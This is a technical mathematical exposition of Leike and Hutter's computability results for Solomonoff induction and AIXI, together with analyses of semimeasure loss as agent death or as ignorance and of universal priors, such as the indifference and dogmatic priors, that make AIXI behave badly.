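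Prediction requires the conditional probability $M(xa)/M(x)$, which is harder to approximate than $M$ itself. A program can approach the numerator and the denominator from below, but their quotient can rise or fall as the estimates improve. For example, estimates of 0.02 for the numerator and 0.04 for the denominator give 0.5. If the denominator rises to 0.10, the quotient drops to 0.2, and if the numerator then rises to 0.08, the quotient climbs to 0.8. The quotient still converges because $M(x)$ is never zero, so the conditional probability is limit computable. It is in neither $\Sigma_1$ nor $\Pi_1$, so no program can approach it from one side only.

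Leike credits Tom Sterkenburg with the simplest proof that the conditional probabilities of $M$ are not in $\Sigma_1$. Suppose a program could confirm every true statement that such a probability exceeds some number. It could then build a sequence in stages. At each stage it tries continuations until it finds one after which the symbol $a$ has probability above one half, and it adds that continuation followed by the other symbol, $b$. The search always succeeds, because after a long enough run of $a$'s another $a$ is almost certain under $M$. The resulting sequence is computable, so the predictions of $M$ for it must become nearly perfect. But the sequence infinitely often continues with a $b$ to which $M$ gave a probability below one half, so no such program exists.

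$M$ is a semimeasure, because some programs stop printing. Solomonoff rescaled its probabilities to add up to 1, and the result is still limit computable. One can also leave out every program that stops printing. This gives the measure mixture,

$$\overline{M}(x) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \sum_{|y| = n} M(xy),$$

which is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$ and never ends. Whether a program prints forever is a $\Pi_2$ question, and the measure mixture is in $\Pi_2$ as well. Its conditional and rescaled forms are in $\Delta_3$.

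Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine for which the measure mixture is not limit computable. On this machine, the code of $n+1$ ones and a zero starts a special program $p_n$, which prints its own code, then simulates program $n$ and prints one more zero for every symbol that $n$ prints. All other codes begin with 0. After 00 the machine runs an ordinary program, and after 01 it runs an ordinary program with zeros and ones swapped in the output. The swap makes the ordinary programs contribute equally to $\overline{M}(1110)$ and $\overline{M}(0001)$. The special program $p_2$, for example, adds $1/16$ to $\overline{M}(1110)$ only if program 2 prints infinitely many symbols, so the difference between the two values is $1/16$ if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If a program's estimates of $\overline{M}$ always converged, the answers computed from them about which programs print forever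 would converge too, which is impossible for a $\Pi_2$ problem of this kind. These papers leave open whether the measure mixture is limit computable for other universal machines.

### Why no AIXI is computable

An agent's policy can be computable even if it is defined using incomputable numbers, for instance if one action is always so much better than the others that rough estimates are enough to identify it. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no computable policy by constructing an environment that simulates the agent.

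Suppose some policy $\pi^*_\xi$ is both optimal in the mixture and computable. Let $\mu$ be an environment that calculates, at every step, which action this policy takes after the history so far. The agent receives reward 0 as long as it takes the calculated action. Once it takes any other action, it receives reward 1 at that step and every later one. Because the policy is computable, $\mu$ is too, so $\mu$ belongs to AIXI's class and has a positive prior weight $w_\mu$.

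If AIXI acts in $\mu$, it always takes the calculated action and receives nothing. By on-policy convergence, its estimate of its own future reward must become correct, so

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

But $\mu$ has given every percept so far a probability of 1, so its weight in the mixture has not fallen below $w_\mu$. If AIXI took a different action now, it would receive the full reward in $\mu$ forever. Averaged over the whole mixture, deviating is therefore worth at least $w_\mu$, and

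$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \geq w_\mu$$

at every step. The optimal value cannot approach zero and also stay above a fixed positive number, so no such computable policy exists. The proof works for every universal Turing machine and for every rule for breaking ties.

No program can simulate AIXI, and the environment that would reward AIXI only for deviating from its own policy lies outside the class. For any computable deterministic policy, however, the corresponding environment is computable. The policy never receives any reward there, although a single different action would bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

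The contradiction depends on a gain that may be tiny. If $\mu$ has a 30-bit program, $w_\mu$ is about one billionth. The proof therefore does not rule out a computable policy whose value is always within, say, 0.1 of the optimum.

### What is enough to compute the policy

Leike and Hutter's upper bounds start from the optimal value, written as a single quotient:

$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{\displaystyle\lim_{m\to\infty} \max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,\sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k\,\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})}{\Gamma_t\;\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}.$$

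The numerator describes a plan that reaches to step $m$, choosing the best action and summing over the possible percepts in turn. Because no reward is negative, a longer plan never lowers the numerator, and neither does a better estimate of the probabilities from below. A program can therefore approach the numerator from below, and the denominator too. As with Solomonoff's conditional probabilities, their quotient is limit computable. (This relies on the recursive definition of value, which counts every reward the agent receives even if the environment ends later.)

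If two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.5, the program's estimates will eventually put them in the right order. If both values are exactly 0.5, the estimates may keep overtaking each other. For example, the program may estimate 0.501 for $\alpha$ and 0.500 for $\beta$, and later 0.5001 and 0.5002. Either action would do, but a policy has to give one of them, and the program's choice may never settle.

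If the policy breaks ties in favor of $\alpha$, it has to take $\alpha$ exactly when $V^*_\nu(h\alpha) \geq V^*_\nu(h\beta)$. For limit-computable values, "greater than" is a $\Sigma_2$ condition and "at least as great as" is a $\Pi_2$ condition. With several actions, the policy has to combine conditions of both kinds, which puts it in $\Delta_3$. Detecting exact ties therefore puts the policy one level above the value function.

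Some environments force an agent to detect ties. In one that Leike and Hutter constructed, the agent observes random bits until the first zero appears, and $n$ is the number of ones before it. The agent then chooses between two actions, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Action $\beta$ brings a reward of 1 forever. The outcome of action $\alpha$ depends on a hidden number $i$ that the environment has drawn, which is 0 with probability $1/2$, 1 with probability $1/4$, 2 with probability $1/8$ and so on. If program $n$ prints at least $i$ symbols, $\alpha$ brings the same reward as $\beta$. Otherwise, the environment ends.

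If program $n$ prints exactly nine symbols, $\alpha$ is worth $1 - 2^{-10}$, about a thousandth less than $\beta$. If it prints 99, the difference is $2^{-100}$. The two actions are equally good only if it prints infinitely many symbols. An agent that takes $\alpha$ in ties therefore takes it exactly when program $n$ prints infinitely many symbols, which is a $\Pi_2$ condition. No limit-computable policy can do this for every $n$.

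Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but their results for AIXI under the recursive definition of value are weaker. They proved that exact AIXI is in $\Delta_3$ and, for some universal machines, $\Sigma_1$-hard. This does not rule out limit computability ($\Delta_2$), because the halting problem is both $\Sigma_1$-hard and limit computable. They did prove a $\Pi_2$ lower bound for AIXI under an older definition of value.

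### Accepting a small loss

An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy never falls more than $\varepsilon$ below the best attainable value, and it need not detect exact ties. A program can settle on an action by keeping its current choice until the estimate for another action is higher by more than $\varepsilon/2$. Once all estimates are within $\varepsilon/8$ of the true values, every further switch improves the true value by at least $\varepsilon/4$. Values cannot exceed 1, so the switching ends. Leike and Hutter's proof instead rounds the values to a finite grid, which also keeps the choice from changing forever. Small losses at successive steps add up, so the tolerance at step $t$ should shrink, for example to $\varepsilon/2^t$, which a program can also handle.

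AIXI therefore has an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy in $\Delta_2$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$, provided the prior is lower semicomputable, as the usual one is. $\varepsilon$ can also shrink to zero over time, at any computable rate, and the policy remains limit computable. Its value then converges to AIXI's optimal value in the mixture.

The agent AI$\mu$, which knows the true environment, is one level lower again if that environment is computable and never ends. A program can then calculate the probabilities to any accuracy and ignore everything beyond the effective horizon, so $\varepsilon$-optimal AI$\mu$ is computable. Exact AI$\mu$ is still in $\Delta_2$ because actions can tie in value.

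A computable problem can still be infeasible to solve. With two actions and two percepts, planning 44 steps ahead (the effective horizon for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$) involves $4^{44}$ branches, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$. Exact planning can be hard even when the environment is known. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, recall that planning in a Markov decision process takes time polynomial in the size of the process, but is in general undecidable if the agent sees only part of the state.

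| Agent | Exactly optimal, finite or infinite horizon | $\varepsilon$-optimal, finite or infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AI$\mu$, which knows a computable environment that never ends | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ (computable) |
| An agent that knows a lower semicomputable environment | $\Delta_3$; $\Pi_2$-hard in some environments | $\Delta_2$; $\Sigma_1$-hard in some environments |
| AIXI | $\Delta_3$; incomputable for every UTM, $\Sigma_1$-hard for some | $\Delta_2$; $\Sigma_1$-hard for some UTMs |

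Leike and Hutter's 2015 table lists finite and infinite horizons separately because, under the older definition of value, an infinite horizon raises AIXI by one level, to $\Delta_4$ for the exact agent and $\Delta_3$ for the $\varepsilon$-optimal one. Their 2017 version uses the recursive definition throughout, under which the horizon does not affect the level. Leike's thesis gives the same levels. The upper bounds are all $\Delta$ levels because a policy picks exactly one of finitely many actions, so any method that can confirm the right action can also reject the others.

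AIXI with a fixed finite lifetime is computable in a trivial sense. An agent that lives for 44 steps can encounter only finitely many histories, so a program can store its optimal policy as a finite table, although nobody knows how to fill in the table. Leike and Hutter therefore ask whether a single program can take any lifetime $m$ and produce the policy for it, and no program can do that for AIXI.

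### A prior that makes AIXI solve the halting problem

The entry in the table for $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI includes a lower bound: for some universal machines, even a policy that is allowed a sizeable loss cannot be computable. Leike and Hutter proved this by constructing an environment $\nu$ and giving it a large weight. Let $\xi$ be the mixture for an ordinary universal machine. The environment $\nu$ follows these rules:

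1. Until the first observation of a zero, every percept has the same probability as under $\xi$. Let $n$ be the number of ones observed before that zero.
2. If the agent's next action is $\alpha$, it receives a reward of $1/2$ at every step from then on.
3. If the next action is $\beta$, the environment runs program $n$. If the program halts, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If the program never halts, no further percept arrives.

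In $\nu$ the agent should take $\beta$ if program $n$ halts and $\alpha$ if it does not. The environment is lower semicomputable, because a program can start with the estimate 0 for the probability of the high reward and raise it when $n$ halts. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac18\,\xi.$$

The new mixture is also universal, because every environment in the class keeps at least an eighth of its old weight. The two coefficients sum to less than 1, which the definition allows.

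Now take any history that ends with the first zero. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ have given this history the same probability, so the evidence has not changed the ratio of their weights, which is still four to one. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 for $\nu$ and 0.2 for $\xi$. Nothing is known about what $\xi$ predicts after either action, except that values lie between 0 and 1. That is enough to compare the actions:

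- If program $n$ halts, $\beta$ is worth at least $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, and $\alpha$ is worth at most $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.6$.
- If program $n$ never halts, $\alpha$ is worth at least $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and $\beta$ is worth at most $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$.

In either case, the wrong action is worth at least 0.2 less than the right one. With the original weights of $1/2$ and $1/8$, Leike and Hutter get a difference of at least $1/8$, so they set $\varepsilon = 1/9$. Any policy that stays within $1/9$ of the optimum must take the right action after every history of this kind. We could therefore find out whether program $n$ halts by giving the policy a history with $n$ ones and a zero and looking at its next action. Such a policy is $\Sigma_1$-hard, so no program can compute it.

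The proof depends on the large weight of $\nu$. If $\nu$ had only a thousandth of the weight, the unknown predictions of $\xi$ could outweigh the difference between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the agent's action would no longer reveal whether the program halts. The $1/9$ bound therefore holds for universal machines designed to give this environment a large weight. For an arbitrary machine, Leike and Hutter proved only that the exactly optimal policy is incomputable.

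### Is limit computability enough?

Leike and Hutter require any ideal of a perfect agent to be at least limit computable, and say that a model that isn't would be "useless to guide practical research". Solomonoff's measure mixture fails this requirement on a specially constructed machine. AIXI meets it if one accepts an arbitrarily small loss, and Leike and Hutter consider their search for a limit-computable perfect agent successful. They also constructed a limit-computable agent that explores more than AIXI does.

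The test is reasonable as a minimum requirement. If no program's guesses converge to what the ideal agent would do, then giving a practical agent more computing time need not bring it closer to the ideal. But passing the test is little evidence that an agent can be approximated in practice, because the halting problem passes it too. The longest time that a halting program of $n$ bits can run grows faster than any computable function of $n$, so no computable rule can determine when to stop waiting for a program to halt.

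AIXI has the same difficulty under the prior $\tfrac12\nu + \tfrac18\xi$. A program that approximates the $\varepsilon$-optimal policy can run indefinitely on one history and revise its choice whenever its estimates change, but an agent in the world has to stop calculating and act. If a computable rule determines when it stops, the whole agent is computable, and after some history its value must be more than $1/9$ below the optimum. Giving it a thousand times as long for every decision may correct its action after many histories, but not after all of them.

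The calculation also doesn't provide a usable estimate of its error. If a program could always bound how far its estimates were from the true values, it could wait until the bound was small enough and then act, which would make the $\varepsilon$-optimal policy computable. Hutter's computable variant AIXI*tl* avoids the problem by limiting the length and running time of the programs it considers. Because AIXI*tl* is computable, it cannot stay within $1/9$ of AIXI's value after every history under the prior with $\nu$, however large the limits.

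## Environments that may end, and the two definitions of value

The proof that a program can approximate AIXI in the limit depends on the definition of value. Under the definition in Hutter's 2005 book, a reward does not count if the environment later stops producing percepts, while under the one Leike and Hutter prefer, it still counts. The two definitions agree in environments that never end, but AIXI's mixture always assigns some probability to the next percept not arriving.

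### Where the missing probability comes from

For every history, AIXI's class contains an environment that produces exactly those percepts and then stops. This environment has a positive prior weight, and the history so far is no evidence against it. The mixture's probabilities for the next percept therefore add up to less than 1 after every history and action. The shortfall is the *semimeasure loss*:

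$$L_\xi(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Suppose environments with 80 percent of the current weight continue whatever the agent does, and the rest stop if it takes action $\alpha$. The loss for $\alpha$ is then 0.2. If the agent takes $\alpha$ and still receives a percept, Bayes' rule removes the environments that would have stopped and rescales the weights of the rest to sum to 1.

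Because the loss can differ between actions, the agent's choice may depend on how good or bad it is for the percepts to stop. The definition of value determines how good or bad stopping is, even if nobody intended it to.

### Two ways to count rewards

The older definition is the *iterative value*:

$$W^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{t:m}} \nu(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a_{t:m}) \sum_{k=t}^{m}\gamma_k r_k.$$

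For a fixed $m$, one adds up the discounted rewards along each percept sequence that reaches step $m$ and weights each total by the probability of the whole sequence. The value is the limit of the sum of these weighted totals as $m$ goes to infinity. The sum leaves out any history that ends before step $m$, so the rewards received in that history are not counted. Leike and Hutter trace this definition to game-playing programs, which look ahead along each line of play and score the position at its end.

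The *recursive value* is the one used so far for AIXI. Written out, it is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k\geq t}\gamma_k \sum_{e_{t:k}} \nu(e_{t:k} \mid h_{<t}\,\|\,a_{t:k})\; r_k.$$

Here the weight of the reward at step $k$ is the probability that the percepts up to step $k$ arrive. What happens after step $k$ makes no difference to it. (Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper has the letters $V$ and $W$ the other way round.)

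Leike and Hutter compare the definitions in an environment with a single decision. Action $\alpha$ pays a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action $\beta$ pays a small reward $\varepsilon$, and the environment continues forever without paying anything more. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first step has a tenth of the total weight, which gives these values:

| Action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
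|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$: reward 1, then the end | 0.1 | 0 |
| $\beta$: reward $\varepsilon$, then 0 forever | $0.1\,\varepsilon$ | $0.1\,\varepsilon$ |

An agent that maximizes iterative value takes $\beta$, however small $\varepsilon$ is, so it does not maximize expected reward. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the agent gives up 99.9 percent of the reward it could have had in exchange for an endless series of zero rewards.

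Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, but at each step there is a 1 percent chance that the environment ends first. The policy's recursive value is about 0.91, but its iterative value is 0 because the environment is certain to end eventually. If every policy carries a constant risk like this, they all have iterative value 0, and an agent that maximizes iterative value has no reason to prefer any of them.

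### Why the recursive value is easier to approximate

In one example environment, $\alpha$ gives a reward of $1/2$ at every step forever, while $\beta$ gives a reward of 1 at each step for as long as some program $n$ keeps printing symbols. After $\beta$, the $k$-th percept arrives only when $n$ has printed its $k$-th symbol.

The iterative value of $\beta$ is 1 if $n$ prints forever and 0 if it ever stops. To choose correctly, the agent has to know whether $n$ prints forever, and no program's guesses about this settle on the right answer for every $n$. The recursive value of $\beta$ is $1 - 0.9^k$ if $n$ prints $k$ symbols and then stops. This value passes $1/2$ at the seventh symbol and never falls afterwards. If $n$ prints a seventh symbol, a program that runs $n$ will eventually reach it.

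Leike and Hutter gave an environment of this kind a large weight in the mixture, as they had with the environment that encodes the halting problem. They proved that on the resulting universal machine, no limit-computable policy stays within $1/9$ of the best iterative value.

The general formulas for the optimal value differ in the same way. With non-negative rewards, a longer plan never lowers the recursive sum. In the iterative formula, an extra step multiplies all the earlier rewards by the probability that one more percept arrives, so the total may fall. A program that has found a high estimate therefore cannot determine whether a longer plan would lower it. Solomonoff's measure mixture has the same defect.

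Leike and Hutter's main positive result, a limit-computable $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for AIXI with an infinite horizon, therefore depends on the recursive value. They introduced the recursive definition mainly for this reason and declined to debate whether environments really end. In the 2017 version they call this definition "arguably the correct one".

Their proof requires rewards of at least 0. Adding a constant can make any bounded rewards positive, but Leike points out that this is only guaranteed to leave the optimal policies unchanged if the environment never ends.

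### The missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the semimeasure loss as the probability that the agent dies. A policy gives an action only after a percept, so an agent that receives no percept can take no further action.

They show that this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state with no reward and no exit. If an environment may end, one can add a "death percept" with reward 0, which arrives with exactly the missing probability and then repeats forever. The new environment never ends, and every policy has the same recursive value in it as in the old one. The recursive definition therefore gives death a reward of 0, although this number appears nowhere in the agent's design.

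Subtracting 1 from every reward the environment gives leaves the reward for death at 0. An agent that expects 0.5 per step if it lives, and that can also end the environment at once, chooses to live before the subtraction. Afterwards it chooses to die, because living would bring −0.5 per step. Subtracting only 0.4 would leave it with 0.1 per step, so it would still choose to live. Martin and colleagues prove that with non-negative rewards, AI$\mu$, the agent that knows its environment, never takes an action that brings certain, immediate death, provided that some other action has a positive value. They also prove that with negative rewards, AI$\mu$ takes such an action whenever there is one.

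These theorems cover only deaths that are certain and immediate. Positive rewards don't always make an agent cautious. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent that maximizes recursive value chooses the action that gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment.

AIXI has to estimate its risk of death. Suppose the environment $\mu$ kills the agent with probability 1 percent at each step. AIXI's class of environments also contains a safe version of $\mu$, with the same percepts in the same proportions but no risk. Each step that the agent survives multiplies the odds of $\mu$ against the safe version by 0.99. If AIXI initially considers $\mu$ a thousand times as likely as the safe version, the odds are about even after 688 steps. Only about one agent in a thousand survives that long, and the true risk for those that do is still 1 percent per step.

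Only the agent's death could shift the odds back towards $\mu$, but a dead agent doesn't update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues prove that these odds never rise. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk of death from the actions it takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk. The second theorem hardly applies to the example, since no agent survives a constant risk forever. But the odds in the example fall at every step, so the longer AIXI survives, the less weight it gives to a danger that AI$\mu$ would keep counting in full.

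The growing confidence does not extend to actions that AIXI avoids. In an example from Martin and colleagues, AIXI can stay on top of a cliff, which is always safe, or jump, which is fatal, and it never jumps. The hypotheses that the fall is fatal and that it is harmless make the same predictions about staying on top, so their relative weights never change. AIXI becomes sure that it will live forever, but it may still believe that a jump would kill it.

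Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device. An agent that prefers death would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They concede that a suicidal agent is dangerous too, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to end itself would be hard. The idea also assumes that the agent expects its percepts to stop when its hardware breaks, and nothing in AIXI's definition guarantees that.

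### The missing probability as ignorance

*I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, an informal essay on research with Hutter, calls the death interpretation "a little forced". The mixture gives an ending a relatively high probability after histories that are simple to describe, because a short program can stop there, and many of these histories have nothing to do with danger. AIXI could also foresee the destruction of its hardware without expecting its percepts to end. It might predict a black camera image and actions that no longer have an effect. The essay proposes treating a program that stops as a hypothesis that makes no further predictions.

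Cole Wyeth and Hutter develop this idea in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) using imprecise probability, a theory in which a belief can be a set of probability distributions. A semimeasure $\nu$ corresponds to the set $\text{Core}(\nu)$ of all distributions that give every event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does. Suppose $\nu$ gives a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 1 forever and 0.3 to a reward of 0 forever, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. The expected value then lies between 0.5 and 0.7.

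To get a single number from such a set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral. For a bounded, non-negative utility function $u$ it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu \;=\; \int_0^\infty \nu(u \geq b)\,db \;=\; \min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)} \int u\,dp.$$

The middle expression adds up, over all thresholds $b$, the probability that $\nu$ gives to a utility of at least $b$. The right side, which is 0.5 in the example, is the expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set. The essay describes an adversary called Murphy, who may give the unassigned probability to any continuation of the history.

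Wyeth and Hutter needed such a theory because they wanted AIXI to pursue any goal, not only a sum of rewards. Their utility function assigns a number to each complete history, including any that ends. They prove that every semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories, in which the probability of ending at a given point equals the semimeasure's loss there. Under the death interpretation, the agent maximizes its expected utility under that distribution.

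An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist if the utility function is continuous, so that events far enough in the future make little difference to it. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent may press a button once, at any step $t$, for an undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$. It always does better by waiting one more step, but if it waits forever, it gets nothing.

The two interpretations agree for standard AIXI. If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the worst continuation of any history is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death. The Choquet integral then equals the recursive value. In general, the pessimistic agent acts like one that expects to die but assigns each ended history the utility of its worst continuation. The death interpretation also allows other utilities for ended histories, and Wyeth and Hutter note that a Choquet integral cannot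 express all of them.

The interpretations give different values when a reward of 0 is impossible. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability $1/2$ and otherwise ends the environment. With the discount $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a recursive value of $2/3$, so an agent that counts the ending as death prefers action 1. The pessimistic agent instead assumes the worst possible continuation after the ending, which still gives a reward of 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth $4/3$, so this agent prefers action 2.

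Pessimism also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever. A pessimistic agent that expects −0.5 per step therefore stays in the environment, whereas the agent of Martin and colleagues would end it. Subtracting a constant from all rewards lowers the worst continuation by the same amount, so the ranking of actions doesn't change.

The ignorance interpretation also has an advantage in computability. If the utility function is non-negative, continuous and lower semicomputable, a program can approach the optimal Choquet value from below. Under the death interpretation this can fail, for instance when rewards may be negative. Wyeth and Hutter note that this advantage does not directly improve the result on $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI, which needs only limit computability. It can, however, help to prove that the computable variant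 AIXI*tl* converges.

Neither the paper nor the essay claims that ignorance justifies expecting the worst. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* leans towards Solomonoff's normalization, which reassigns the missing probability to the programs that still make predictions. In support, the essay cites a result that the normalized predictor can learn to predict selected bits of partly adversarial sequences where the original predictor fails. But normalization can be dangerous for an agent. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.1, and the other 0.9 is missing. Its value is 0.1 under both the death interpretation and the pessimistic one, but 1 after normalization. A normalized agent would choose this action over a guaranteed value of 0.5. If the missing probability did stand for death, the agent would be accepting a 90 percent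 chance of dying.

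## Universal priors that make AIXI fail, and the search for a natural one

A universal prior must give every environment in AIXI's class a positive weight, but any single weight can be arbitrarily small. In 2015 Leike and Hutter used this freedom to construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly. Changing the universal Turing machine that defines the prior causes a predictor to make only a fixed number of extra errors, but they conclude that no such invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

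### The indifference prior

The simpler construction needs an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, which cares about nothing that happens later. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Take an ordinary universal machine $U$ and build a new machine $U'$ that treats the first $m$ bits of every program as a key $s$. Where the key has a 1, $U'$ flips the agent's action, and where it has a 0, $U'$ leaves the action alone. It then runs the rest of the program, $p$, on $U$ with the altered actions:

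$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\; a_{1:t}) = U(p,\; a_{1:t} \oplus s_{1:t}).$$

Here $\oplus$ stands for the flipping, which stops after step $m$. The new machine is universal because with a key of $m$ zeros it does exactly what $U$ does.

In the universal mixture, all $2^m$ keys have the same weight. Take $m = 2$. Under the keys 00, 01, 10 and 11, the actions 00 turn into 00, 01, 10 and 11. The actions 10 turn into 10, 11, 00 and 01, which are the same four pairs in a different order. Averaging over the keys therefore gives the same result whatever the agent does:

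$$\xi'(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = 2^{-m} \sum_{s_{1:m}} \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, s_{1:m}).$$

The agent's actions do not appear on the right side, so AIXI with this prior believes that nothing it does in its lifetime affects its percepts. All policies are then optimal, and its behaviour depends entirely on the rule for breaking ties. Experience does not help, because each bit of the key affects only one action, and the bits already used carry no information about the next one. With more than two actions, the same proof works if the machine shifts each action by a random number of places in a fixed cycle.

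The key has to be as long as the agent's life, because an agent that lives one step longer can influence its last percept in the ordinary way. Under geometric discounting, the steps after the key runs out always have some weight, though it may be small. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a key of 44 bits, the values of any two policies at the first step differ by less than 0.01.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction also works for agents with an infinite horizon. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as doing nothing or always repeating the same action. Let $\xi$ be the mixture for an ordinary universal machine, and let $\nu$ be an environment with two rules:

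1. As long as the agent takes the actions that $\pi$ prescribes, every percept has the same probability as under $\xi$.
2. From the agent's first other action on, the reward is 0 forever.

Leike and Hutter call a reward of 0 forever "hell", and they call the resulting prior dogmatic because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology $\pi$. The policy has to be computable so that a program can check whether the agent is still following it. The new mixture is

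$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This mixture is universal for the same reason as the one that makes AIXI solve the halting problem.

Take $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The weights are then 0.5 for $\nu$ and 0.05 for $\xi$, or ten to one. Suppose the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave its percepts the same probability, so the odds are still ten to one. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.909 and 0.091. The agent now compares two choices:

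- If it deviates from $\pi$, it receives nothing under $\nu$ and at most full reward under $\xi$. Deviating is worth at most $0.909 \times 0 + 0.091 \times 1 = 0.091$.
- If it keeps obeying, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions, so obeying is worth at least $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, the value that $\xi$ gives to $\pi$ after the history $h$. Whenever this value exceeds 0.1, obeying is worth more than 0.1.

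Obeying is then the only optimal action. For a general $\varepsilon$, deviating has value at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ after every history $h$ on which it has obeyed so far and for which $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ exceeds $\varepsilon$.

The agent never gets evidence against its belief in hell, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ differ only in what they predict after a deviation. After a million steps of obedience, the weight of $\nu$ is still 0.909. Since $\nu$ rules out any positive reward after a deviation, a single deviation would usually refute it. Once the agent received a positive reward, $\nu$ would drop out of the mixture and the agent would continue as ordinary AIXI with the prior behind $\xi$. But the figure of 0.091 already includes everything the agent could gain from that discovery.

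In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, a more patient agent was more willing to experiment because it could return to the safe action after a bad result. Here it can't recover, because hell is permanent. The bound of 0.091 holds for every discount function, so an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ follows $\pi$ as strictly as one with $\gamma = 0.9$. It may deviate only when it expects very little reward from $\pi$ and so has little to lose.

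Leike later reworked the proof. He paired every environment with a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ and gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The twins together get weight $1-\varepsilon$ and the originals get $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, deviating has a value of at most 0.1. This version also works for classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. Leike concludes that a suitable reweighting can make any Bayesian agent dogmatic if its class includes environments from which it cannot recover.

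### Stuck on one arm, or right about every third bit

Suppose that $\pi$ always takes the safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5, while the risky action would give 1 at every step. The dogmatic agent does not try the risky action, even if $\xi$ alone assigns probability 1 to this reward, because it values the safe action at about 0.5 and the risky one at no more than 0.091. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on any bandit arm, or in any loop of a Markov decision process, that has a positive expected reward.

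The theorem's condition concerns the agent's estimate of the value of $\pi$, not the true value. In a deterministic environment, following $\pi$ produces only one history. The estimate is never zero along this history, because $\xi$ leaves some weight on environments that give high reward from then on. By on-policy convergence, the estimate also approaches the true value. If the true value has a positive lower bound along the history, the estimate therefore has one too, and any $\varepsilon$ below the estimate's bound keeps the agent on $\pi$ forever.

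Leike and Hutter apply the same reasoning to prediction. The agent guesses the next bit of a sequence at every step and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns $1/3$ on average. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this policy too, and it then does worse than guessing by coin flip, which earns $1/2$ on average.

AIXI does succeed at this task if it looks only one step ahead, a result that Leike and Hutter credit to Hutter's 2005 book. The dogmatic prior cannot prevent this when the sequence is computable. Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true environment. The correct guess always earns 1 there, so the best available action has an expected reward of at least $w$. The mixture therefore gives a wrong guess by the agent a probability of at most $1-w$. Each error multiplies the probability of the whole history under the mixture by at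 most $1-w$, but this probability can never fall below $w$. For $w = 0.001$, the agent makes at most about 6,900 errors in total.

The argument fails with a longer horizon, because the agent can accept a wrong guess now for the rewards it expects from $\pi$ later. The exception does not extend to bandits either, because an agent that looks one step ahead still prefers an arm that yields 0.5 to a deviation worth at most 0.091.

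### Intelligence scores under different machines

A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its value in a universal mixture of environments. AIXI has the highest intelligence if that mixture is the one AIXI uses, but the definition allows other universal mixtures.

A suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate any computable policy $\pi$ for any chosen finite number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, imitating $\pi$ for 44 steps brings AIXI's value within 0.01 of the value of $\pi$ in every environment, even an incomputable one. There are only finitely many histories of up to 44 steps, and $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ is positive after each of them, so some $\varepsilon$ is smaller than all these values. The dogmatic prior with this $\varepsilon$ makes AIXI imitate $\pi$ for all 44 steps. Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions from such constructions.

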